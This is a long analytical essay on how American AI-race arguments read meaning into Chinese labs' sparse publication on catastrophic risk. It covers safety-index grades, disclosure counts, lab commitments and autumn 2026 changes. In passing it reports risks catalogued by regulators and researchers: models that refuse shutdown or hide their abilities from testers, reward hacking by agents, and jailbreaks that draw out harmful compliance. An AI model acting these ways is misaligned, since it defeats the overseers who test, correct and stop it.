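# What American Race Arguments Infer from Chinese AI Labs' Silence on Safety

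## What is the argument from Chinese labs' silence?

The argument from Chinese labs' silence is part of the American debate over whether to slow the development of artificial intelligence. The companies that build China's most capable AI models have published far less than the leading American companies about catastrophic risk, the risk of very large harm from advanced AI. For example, someone could use a model to help carry out a biological or cyber attack, or people could lose control of an AI system, meaning they can no longer correct or stop it. Some participants in the debate infer from this silence that China does not take these dangers seriously and will not slow down, and that the United States therefore cannot slow down either.

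The silence props up one part of a broader argument, usually called the race argument. The American journalist Derek Thompson often hears it when he talks to people about AI safety. As Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reports it, the logic has four steps:

1. The United States must slow AI development before it builds a machine that escapes human control.
2. It cannot slow down unless China does.
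3. China will not slow down.
4. So the United States cannot slow down.

"Slowing down" here means deliberately reducing the pace at which developers build more capable models, whether one company does it alone or several countries do it together. The second step treats the two countries as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The third step is a prediction about China, and many people who rely on it know little about the country. Thompson has repeatedly heard very clever people around the AI industry admit that they are not China experts and then defend American strategy with a claim about China.

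The first and last steps are also hard to reconcile, since together they imply that the United States must do something it cannot do. Some people drop only the first step. House Speaker Mike Johnson, for instance, said in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China, according to a Reuters report cited in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Others keep the first two steps and treat the third as something diplomacy might change. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed that month to pace frontier development worldwide, which he said would "require cooperation with China" (The News International, 2026, *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?*). Both camps need to know whether the third step is true. Yet *The Art of (Not) Making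 an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) observes that people usually assume cooperation with Beijing on these risks is impossible. Thorbecke adds that AI executives often say China leaves them no choice, when the fiercest pressure on them seems to come from one another.

People use the labs' silence as evidence for the third step. Nobody can observe what Chinese companies will do next year, so people look for signs, and a lab's published safety work is easy to check from abroad. They reason roughly as follows. A lab that took catastrophic risk seriously would test its models for it, and a lab that ran such tests would publish the results, as the leading American labs do. Chinese labs publish few results of this kind, so they probably do not run the tests, so they probably do not take the risk seriously, and people who do not take a risk seriously will not slow down to avoid it. This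 is an argument from silence, which infers that something did not happen or does not exist because no one has reported it. If any of these inferences fails, the argument does not support the third step.

### The labs and what they could have published

The Chinese frontier labs are chiefly these six companies:

- DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025 and set off the largest one-day loss in value that any company had suffered on the US stock market. The company that lost was the chipmaker Nvidia.
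- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing company, makes the Qwen models, which developers use all over the world.
- Moonshot AI, a startup, makes the Kimi models.
- Zhipu, which also goes by the name Z.ai, makes the GLM models.
- Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, makes the Hy models.
- ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, also builds its own general-purpose models.

Several of these companies publish detailed papers on how they build their models and how well the models perform. "Safety silence" means that a lab has not published how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. This silence varies from lab to lab and has been changing. In December 2026, Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a sideshow.

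Two kinds of document matter most when people compare the countries. A system card is published with a model, and in it the developer reports how it tested the model for risks and what it found, such as whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen or break into a computer network, or whether it deceived its testers. A frontier safety framework is a company policy that applies across models, in which the developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, such as tightening security or holding back a release.

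Outsiders lack the developer's own test results for a particular model when there is no system card, and lack a promise about the developer's future conduct when there is no framework. The promise has more to do with whether a company would ever slow down. A lab could test carefully before each release without committing itself to anything, or publish an impressive framework and test very little.

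Many of the leading Chinese models have open weights. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, profiles four such model families. The developer of an open-weight model releases its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own computers and modify it, and the developer cannot recall it. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a non-binding guide from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, warns that users may remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms, and that no one can push a repair to every copy. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, likewise takes the spread of these models to show the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer.

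Testing before release matters more for an open model, because the developer can do little about a problem it discovers afterwards. A missing system card is therefore more worrying. But outsiders can test an open model's abilities themselves, even if the lab says nothing about them. They still can't tell what the lab knew when it released the model, or whether that knowledge affected its decision.

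### Four conclusions, each with its own evidence

People who argue from the silence tend to move quickly between four claims:

(a) The labs do no serious private work on catastrophic risk.

(b) Their leaders do not believe in the risk.

(c) The labs would not slow down.

(d) The Chinese state would not slow down, or would not keep an agreement to do so.

The race argument requires something close to (d), but published safety documents bear most directly on (a), which differs considerably from (d).

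Claim (a) is about what happens inside companies, so relevant evidence would include staff numbers, internal test results and employees' accounts. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results, according to Lee (2026) in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation. This report does not show how good the tests are, but it is enough to show that a lab may run tests even if it publishes none.

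Claim (b) is about belief, but a lab might do little safety work for reasons other than disbelief. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers. He says they watch American labs deal with the hard problems of alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend) and security, and expect to piggyback on the results. If he is right, a Chinese executive could believe the danger is real and still spend almost nothing on it. Claim (a) would then be largely true and (b) false. That would hardly be reassuring, but it would call for a different American response than disbelief would.

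Claim (c) is about what a lab would do, and believing in a danger does not determine that either. In September 2026, a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote a blog post that went viral in China, parts of which are translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). Liu expected AI to match his own specialist skills within a year and feared a future in which a few companies hold most resources. He kept working because he reasoned that other companies would build the same models and end his career even if he stopped, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Liu is an employee, not an executive, and he was worried about jobs and concentrated power rather than loss of control. Still, his reasoning has the same structure as the American race argument, and it led him to keep building a technology he openly feared.

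Claim (d) concerns the state, which shows the same gap between belief and restraint. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay that set out six kinds of AI risk. Lee notes that Chen proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and better monitoring, but not slower development. Rao (2026) summarizes this position in the headline *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*.

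"Would not slow down" is also ambiguous, whether it is said of companies or governments. It can mean that China would not slow down alone, that it would not do so on American terms, or that it would not do so even if the United States did the same and each side could check the other. The race argument depends on the third meaning, but evidence for the first two is much easier to find. For example, Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told The News International that China was "definitely not receptive", but he was talking about a pause shaped by American firms.

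### From the labs to the state

The step from (c) to (d) is a separate inference, from companies to a government. An obvious reason to make it is that the Chinese state has great power over its AI companies. China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, explains that a developer must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and meet its standards before launching it legally. Companies under such close supervision might reflect what the government wants.

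But the Chinese state controls the labs and can order a slowdown they would never have chosen, so their reluctance is weak evidence about its plans. State control can also cause silence by itself. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quietness of the Chinese debate to "control, not consent". If that also holds for companies, their silence may reflect what they feel free to say more than what they or their rulers think.

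The labs and the leadership also seem to want different things from AI. DeepSeek and Moonshot both say their goal is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a machine that would outdo human experts across domains. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Thompson that Xi Jinping sees AI as something that will improve a huge number of industries. The government is not united either. Lee says the security ministry and the internet regulator favour control while the planning and industry ministries favour speed, though she grants that the division is less clear in practice and that all of them answer to the Party centre.

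In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) sets this warning beside the labs' public remarks. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". Anyone who had inferred the Party's view from the companies' remarks would have missed the warning. Inferring a policy from the warning would be just as rash, because the article did not call for slowing down and some readers took it to be the journal's own opinion.

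### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which complicates all of this evidence. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026), whose English title is *Not All anquan Is the Same*, explains that in engineering, safety concerns the harm a system may do to the world around it, while security concerns the harm outside threats may do to the system. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, English speakers could see that its priorities had shifted, but the change is invisible in a Chinese text that uses *anquan* for both words. Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, wants Chinese engineers to adopt a separate word for security, because reviewers who see only "an *anquan* problem" may never ask which kind they face.

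Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security", and the choice can look arbitrary. DataGuidance's *China* (2024), a short legal news item, calls a Chinese document a "safety" framework in its headline and a "Security" framework in its text.

So a Chinese document on AI *anquan* may concern censorship, protection against hackers, loss of control, or all three. Americans will overstate the amount of work on catastrophic risk if they count every such document, and will miss some of it if they dismiss them all as censorship.

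In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, and specialists disagreed over how to interpret it. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought it strongly resembled international thinking about safeguards against catastrophic risk. China Media Project urged caution, because ten of the signatories had also contributed to official *anquan* standards with a rather different emphasis. Those standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it monthly and guard against 31 risks, the first of which is violating "core socialist values". A lab could do a lot of *anquan* testing under these rules without learning whether its model can help someone make a weapon.

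Later documents make it harder to argue that China's concern with AI safety is only about censorship. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that version 2.0 of TC260's framework, from September 2025, also covers loss of human control, terrorists who might learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI, and criminals who might retrain open models. But they judged that control of political content had driven China's binding AI rules up to then and would probably remain the main priority.

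The 2026 version uses the word *anquan* broadly. Officials released it at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Its cover translates *anquan* as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. The *anquan* risks TC260 identifies include illegal output, foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips, and models that refuse to shut down or hide their abilities from the people testing them.

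## How much have Chinese labs published about catastrophic risk?

Until the autumn of 2026, the Chinese labs published very little about catastrophic risk, though they were never completely silent and some published much less than others. The amount also depends on whether one counts everything they published about *anquan* or only the part about catastrophic risk.

### How the labs scored on safety

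The fullest comparison between Chinese and Western companies is the *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on eight companies up to 8 November. It used model cards, research papers and benchmark results, and sent the companies a survey about things they rarely publish, such as how they protect whistleblowers and whether outsiders test their models before release. It sorted the evidence under 35 indicators in six domains. Eight outside experts, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing, graded each company from A to F in each domain. The institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as zero.

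The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* came out in July and uses evidence up to 3 June. It used nearly the same method as before, with 37 indicators and seven experts, and added the French company Mistral.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
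| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) | F | F |

The overall grade reflects much more than what a company publishes about catastrophic risk. The experts also considered how models did on safety benchmarks, whether companies watermark AI-generated content and, from summer 2026, their military work. Two of the six domains are more relevant to whether companies are silent about catastrophic risk. The risk assessment domain covers tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company or by outsiders, and the safety frameworks domain covers the policies meant to govern what happens after such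 tests. All three Chinese companies failed risk assessment in summer 2026, and none got better than a D- for its framework.

DeepSeek and Alibaba had not published basic safety documents. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised them to set up and publish a "foundational" safety framework and a process for assessing risk, starting with system cards and simple model evaluations. The leading American companies already published such material, and the institute criticized them for vague thresholds and for outside reviewers who were not independent enough.

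Zhipu was ahead of DeepSeek and Alibaba. It had recently shared more about how it assesses risk, and it let outside evaluators publish their results without censorship. Its D+ for risk assessment that December was better than the D that Meta and xAI received. It also answered the institute's survey for both editions. DeepSeek and Alibaba answered neither, so the experts had less information when grading them.

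By summer 2026 none of the three had published a safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute urged each of them to publish one along with a whistleblower policy. It attributed their ratings more to Chinese regulation than to their own leadership, and described leaving the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance as a strategy of "complete passivity". The institute did credit Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its models' propensity for misalignment, meaning how readily they depart from what their developers intend. That disclosure concerns a risk close to loss of control, though people often describe Alibaba as having disclosed nothing of the kind.

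DeepSeek's score fell by 0.55 between the two editions, more than any other company's, and xAI's fell by 0.52. Some of DeepSeek's drop may be due to the change of experts and the new indicators, so small differences between editions mean little.

The failing grades went to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, one company each from the United States, China and Europe, and the institute concluded that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one". That conclusion fits the bottom of the table, where xAI scored below two of the three Chinese companies, but the four highest scores all went to American companies or their subsidiaries. The gap between the two countries therefore depends on which companies are compared, since Anthropic scored far above DeepSeek but Zhipu scored slightly above xAI. The index also leaves out Moonshot, Tencent and ByteDance, so it cannot support a claim about all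 the Chinese frontier labs.

A company can be fairly open in general and still disclose little about catastrophic risk. Stanford's *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, whose December 2025 edition included a report on DeepSeek, gives companies up to 100 points for what they disclose on topics from training data to usage policies. DeepSeek got 32, about the same as OpenAI (35) and Meta (31), while Anthropic got 46 and Alibaba 26. On that measure, DeepSeek looks ordinary for a secretive industry. But the F its safety framework received the same month shows that it was reticent about catastrophic risk in particular.

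### What the 3.6% figure counts

The other figure that people quote comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. Reuters reported the firm's findings in October 2026, and China Economic Review summarized them in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. These include all six frontier labs, three of which the index omits.

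The researchers counted a release only if they could match a published safety-evaluation result to that specific model. They found such a result for 31 releases, or 3.6% of the total. Only nine releases (1.1%) had one available at or before launch. They found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. For the other 13, the companies evidently disclosed something about safety, but no evaluation result for the specific model.

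When Thorbecke cited the analysis in December, she wrote that only 3.6% of the releases "were accompanied by a published safety report from the developer". This wording makes Chinese disclosure look rather better than SemiAnalysis found it to be. Only the nine early results accompanied a release in the ordinary sense. The other 22 came later, when anyone using an open model would already have had the weights. A "safety report" also sounds like a system card, but the researchers counted any evaluation result they could match to a model, which might be much less than a system card.

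The denominator makes the 3.6% look worse than it is. Nine companies cannot have built 857 flagship models in less than six years, so most of the releases must be smaller models, specialised ones and variants. A lab that publishes a thorough system card for its flagship and then releases ten small variants without one has documented the model most likely to be dangerous, yet it has a rate of only one in eleven, or 9%. A company that released only a few large models would have a much higher rate for the same conduct. The count also starts in 2021, before it was normal for any developer to publish system cards. China Economic Review gives no figure for American companies on the same basis, so the 3.6% does not measure a gap between the countries.

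Even allowing for all this, the number of results is tiny. Thirty-one results across nine companies is an average of between three and four each over nearly six years, and each company has released a greater number of important models. The number of results about catastrophic risk may be smaller still, since a result about offensive content would presumably have counted too.

Outsiders could not tell from DeepSeek's publications whether the company had tested its V3.2 model for safety, and Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticized the company for not making this clear. The article said V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but argued that developers need to know whether a model is that capable before they release its weights.

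Companies could have run tests privately, as China Economic Review also notes. Some published results would also fail SemiAnalysis's requirement that they be matched to a particular model. AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, has usually removed models' names from its published evaluation results. In February 2026 the academy added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains to its safety benchmark. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list, and according to the newsletter it was unclear when the academy would publish results on the rest.

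### What the labs have promised

Zhipu has made the most demanding promise. In May 2024 it was the only Chinese company among the sixteen that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. The signatories agreed to assess severe risks from their models, set thresholds at which those risks would become intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, explaining how they would do this.

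No authority can punish a company that ignores these voluntary commitments. Most of what they require happens inside the company, where outsiders can't see it, but anyone can check whether a company has published the framework it promised. The Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu still had not published one by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. TNW's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Zhipu published none for GLM-5.2 either, and that it did not answer TechCrunch's questions.

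Zhipu broke its promise to publish a safety framework, the one part of its commitment that outsiders can easily check. Many other companies kept theirs. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. But the institute also had to ask Mistral, which signed in Seoul too, for a framework.

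The domestic *anquan* pledge of December 2024, sponsored by the state-backed AI Industry Alliance, requires less than the Seoul commitments. Signatories promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses as an attacker would, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety measures and support research on frontier risks. Many American companies make similar promises. The pledge does not include the central promise from Seoul, to set thresholds in advance and stop if a model crosses them, and it does not require anyone to publish a framework by a certain date. An outsider would find it hard to show that a signatory had broken the pledge.

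The companies did promise to be open, however, and their record since then is poor. Eighteen months after signing, DeepSeek and Alibaba had not published a framework, and both failed the index's risk assessment domain. Because the promise included no measure of openness, a company can claim to have become "more open" after almost any disclosure.

In early February 2026, thirteen Chinese companies signed a further set of commitments on the safety of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The AI Industry Alliance led this effort too. AI Safety in China mentions the signing as part of the alliance's record on agent safety, but it does not give the terms or any arrangement for checking them. The alliance does run security tests of cloud providers that host agents, but these tests do not cover what AI labs disclose about their models.

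### The change in autumn 2026

Zhipu's launch of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 came first, and it shows that a lab can reveal a lot about a dangerous capability without treating it as a danger. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu tested the model on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can develop attacks on real software vulnerabilities. Of the models Zhipu tested, only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better. Zhipu also opened a public site about the more than 2,400 security flaws that its GLM models had found. Zhipu classed over 1,000 of these as critical or high in severity.

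An American system card would normally list a score like that under dangerous capabilities and describe what the company had done about it. Zhipu published it as a sign of quality. Outsiders learned something important about catastrophic risk from the company itself, but a search for safety documents might well miss it. Axios contrasted Chinese labs, which were tuning their open models to be better at cyber tasks, with some American labs, which were slowing releases over security risks.

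Zhipu then showed some caution with the same model. According to Thorbecke, it conducted security reviews before releasing the weights in stages. AI Safety in China covered the staged release on 10 September, so the change began slightly before SemiAnalysis stopped counting.

Moonshot went further in October and deliberately reduced the cyber capabilities of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Thorbecke. AI Safety in China reported the change on 29 October under the heading "Kimi curbs cyber offense". People were already using the model by then; on 23 October the programmer Simon Willison wrote about trying it (Willison 2026). Moonshot competes on benchmark scores, so weakening its model in a field that Zhipu had advertised two months earlier was a real sacrifice. The decision also suggests that someone at Moonshot had considered how people could misuse the model.

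Tencent published the most. On 4 November it announced Hy4 and said it would release the weights and system cards "in the coming days". The system card is 81 pages long and includes evaluations of frontier risks by independent third parties. Thorbecke says no major Chinese AI company had done this before. In the announcement, Tencent stressed cybersecurity and biological safety and said it had trained Hy4 on defensive security data. Chang (2026), in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*, adds that Tencent limited the cybersecurity data to make the model less useful for attacks.

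However, the card came late for people who worry about open weights. Tencent (2026) had open-sourced a 770-billion-parameter preview of Hy4 on 28 August, so anyone could download an early form of the model more than two months before the company announced the card.

The other is about recursive self-improvement. In the announcement that promises the card, Tencent says that Hy4 is "advancing into the next stage" of it, and reports that the model improved the infrastructure for training smaller models of the same design. Many researchers think this ability could lead to loss of control. Tencent lists it as an achievement under scientific research, and its safety section covers only hackers and biology.

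DeepSeek, the lab with the worst grade of the three Chinese companies in the index, commissioned a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, according to Thorbecke, who does not say what the assessors found or how much of their work DeepSeek made public. The assessment is still notable because Chinese rules require developers to test for forbidden content, a very different subject. In October, AI Safety in China also covered how DeepSeek tries to prevent reward hacking by agents, in which a system scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted.

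Thorbecke reports that Alibaba announced new guardrails for its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. It may have kept that version closed for commercial reasons as well as safety, since a company can charge for access to a model that nobody else can run. Thorbecke does not list ByteDance, but AI Safety in China reported in mid-October that the company had a new safety department.

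Only some of these steps break the labs' silence on safety. Tencent published test results, which had been missing. DeepSeek arranged a test, Moonshot and Alibaba changed their products, Zhipu changed how it released a product, and ByteDance reorganised its staff. All of these steps are evidence about how seriously the companies take the risk, and some may be better evidence than a long document would be. But if SemiAnalysis repeated its count with a cutoff of 1 December, only Tencent's card would clearly add to the total.

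### Who has published what

The table is current to December 2026, except for the frameworks column, which comes from the index and is current only to June.

| Lab | Frontier safety framework | Published results on catastrophic risk | Other steps, August to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Not in the index | 81-page system card for Hy4, with outside evaluations | Limited cybersecurity training data |
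| DeepSeek | None | Commissioned an outside assessment of loss of control for V4 Pro; extent of publication unclear | Measures against reward hacking |
| Zhipu | None, despite its Seoul pledge | Hacking scores for GLM-5.3, which it presented as a strength | Security reviews; released weights in stages |
| Alibaba | None | Some disclosure about misalignment by summer 2026 | New guardrails; kept its more powerful model closed |
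| Moonshot | Not in the index | None in Thorbecke's account | Reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| ByteDance | Not in the index | None in Thorbecke's account | New safety department |

Several common claims about the silence are now out of date. Tencent's card, released in November, included outside evaluations of frontier risks, so it is no longer true that no major Chinese lab has published any. Alibaba and Zhipu no longer put their best models online as soon as they finish them. DeepSeek has told the public little about loss of control, but it does not ignore the problem.

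The stronger claim, that Chinese labs publish no safety results, was false even before the autumn, because SemiAnalysis had already found 31. SemiAnalysis's figure of 3.6% is still accurate for the years it covers, but people mistakenly quote it as current or treat it as a count of system cards.

The claim about frameworks has held up best. None of the three Chinese companies in the index had published one by June 2026, and none of the steps Thorbecke lists from the autumn is a framework. Even Tencent's 81-page document is about Hy4 and does not commit the company to holding back later models.

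## Who in the American debate draws conclusions from the silence?

Few of the prominent Americans who made the race argument in 2025 and 2026 based it on what Chinese labs had failed to publish. Anthropic came closest, in a May 2026 policy paper, but it used the silence to argue for tighter export controls on chips. Others relied on how Chinese models behaved in tests, or on China's incentives and ambitions. In widely reported remarks in September 2026, President Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said little about whether China would slow down and warned of what would happen if it won.

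These are the most prominent speakers, not a representative sample. Congressional witnesses and think tank analysts may have cited the silence more often.

### Anthropic's count of safety publications

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) appeals directly to the silence. It describes two possible outcomes of the competition between the United States and China by that year. In one, the American government has closed the gaps in its export controls, and democracies hold a commanding lead in AI. In the other, the gaps remain, and Chinese companies have caught up or moved ahead. Anthropic wants the first outcome mainly because it fears how the Chinese Communist Party would use the most capable AI, for example to automate repression at home and strengthen its army and hackers.

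Anthropic also gives safety as a reason to want an American lead. It argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without sensible precautions and would make governments reluctant to regulate. It adds that Chinese labs already lag behind American ones in safety practices, and cites as evidence that "only 3 out of 13 top Chinese AI labs published any safety evaluation results" as of 2025. None of them disclosed evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

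Anthropic treats missing publications as a sign of weak practice, which is an argument from silence. In the same passage, it says that growing numbers of researchers in China's labs and policy community are concerned about AI safety, but that their concern has not yet brought the labs' practices up to American standards. So Anthropic infers something like claim (a), that the labs do little serious work on catastrophic risk, but largely rejects claim (b), that people there do not believe in that risk. It does not use the count to predict whether China would slow down.

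The count is also a poor measure of how much the labs published, since a single result for a single model would qualify a lab as one of the three. Anthropic is comparing the two countries, but the passage gives no equivalent count for American labs. And because the count covers 2025, it leaves out Tencent's system card and the other changes of autumn 2026.

Anthropic supports the count with test results. It cites the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, which found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American reference models. It also cites an independent April 2026 assessment in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to weapons of mass destruction far more often than American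 frontier models did. These results are better evidence of practice than missing documents are, because the testers could observe what the lab had built.

Most of Anthropic's case for export controls rests on the character of the Chinese government and the military uses of AI, so it would still hold if every Chinese lab published a system card. Anthropic competes with these labs and would benefit if they had fewer chips. That is a good reason to check Anthropic's count, which outsiders can do, but not to dismiss it.

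### Results from safety tests

Amodei had complained about DeepSeek more than a year earlier, based on a test Anthropic ran itself. Jordan Schneider interviewed him in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, for ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. Amodei said Anthropic checks whether models can produce information about biological weapons that can't be found on Google or easily found in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" because it had no blocks whatsoever against producing such information.

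He thought no model of the time was "literally dangerous in this way", although models might become so later that year or the next. He advised DeepSeek to take the risks seriously and said he would be happy for it to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

Amodei gave no scores in the interview and did not say how many questions Anthropic had asked. The lack of blocks is direct evidence that DeepSeek had not effectively trained its model to refuse, but it does not show why. DeepSeek might never have thought about biological weapons, might have thought about them and not cared, or might have judged its model too weak to be dangerous, as Amodei did. Other developers had evidently installed some blocks anyway, so DeepSeek was at least less cautious than they were.

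Two committees of the House of Representatives also relied on what Chinese models can do. In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party began to investigate why American companies were adopting these models. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, received classified briefings, and published a joint report in November. They reached five findings:

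1. American companies already use Chinese open models widely, and much of this use is hard to track.
2. The models are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best, and no American open model competes with them at the same price and performance.
3. Much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities that its developers extracted from American models.
4. China distributes open models deliberately, to make other countries dependent on them.
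5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how they behave.

None of these findings, as worded, is about missing safety publications. The fifth comes closest to catastrophic risk, and the chairmen cite outside assessments in the foreword to support their concern about hacking. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The National Institute of Standards and Technology called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. The chairmen add that anyone could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

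This is almost the opposite of an argument from silence, since Zhipu had itself advertised GLM-5.3's hacking ability. More disclosure would also do little to reassure the committees. If users can remove an open model's safeguards so easily, a system card describing them carefully does not make the released weights safer.

### Incentives, ambition and enforcement

Amodei had argued earlier in the ChinaTalk interview that the United States could not slow down, and he did not base that argument on the bioweapons test. Opponents of American AI legislation had said that if the country slowed itself down, "China will just jump ahead and beat us", and Amodei called this "absolutely correct". He explained that one law can cover all Western companies, so each can know that the others are taking the same precautions, but nothing similar binds the United States and China. Both have strong economic and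 military reasons to keep going.

Amodei thought that really compelling evidence of a danger to every country might change this, and he told people who wanted a pause that their first task was to develop that evidence. He had also heard that American officials who tried to talk to China about AI safety had met little interest, though he pointed out that he had not been there. He was drawing on a kind of silence, but it was the Chinese government's rather than the labs'.

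Amodei made the most general version of the argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company held back, its rivals would build it almost as soon. Even if every company in the democracies agreed to stop or slow down, he wrote, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He could not see how anyone would convince them to stop, because AI is enormously valuable to them and no one has a meaningful way to enforce an agreement.

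This argument would be just as strong if every Chinese lab published excellent system cards, and it applies to the United States with few changes. Amodei more or less says so himself when he complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even chip export controls and judicious regulation because there is so much money to be made from AI. A Chinese official who read his essay could reasonably conclude that the Americans would not stop either.

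The claim about enforcement matters most. If each government could check what the other was doing, each could make its own restraint conditional on the other's, and the value of AI would no longer settle whether to race. Whether such checks are possible depends on things like how easily a country can hide a data centre, and the labs' publications contain very little evidence about that.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, put more weight on ideology. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Chhabra (2025) said the Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance" of the most critical technologies and has no interest in coexistence. He cited Xi Jinping's remarks to a Politburo study session in April 2025, in which Xi admitted that China lacked some key technologies and urged officials to "face up to the gap"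 and "firmly seize the initiative" in AI.

Xi's remarks are good evidence that he wants China to catch up. They are weaker evidence that he would reject a mutual slowdown, because a government can want to lead in a technology and still prefer a limit that also binds its rival over a race it might lose. Matt Sheehan thinks Xi mainly hopes AI will improve a huge number of industries. That would also leave more room for an agreement, because a limit on the most capable models would not necessarily stop factories and hospitals from using existing ones.

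Chhabra most wanted senators to remember that access to advanced chips, and to the tools for making them, was the biggest factor within American control that could let China close the gap. He asked them to keep strict controls on both and to resist pressure to sell China chips that came close to Nvidia's Blackwell line. He was not arguing against a deal with China, so he did not need to show that China would refuse one.

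### Warnings about losing

In September 2026 the four biggest American AI labs endorsed slowing the development of their models, and some members of Congress wanted a law. House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries called for decisive action to slow the pace, but Johnson disagreed. On 13 September, the day after Amodei published an essay supporting a slowdown, Johnson told CNN that Congress should resist an emergency moratorium (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026). He warned that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026).

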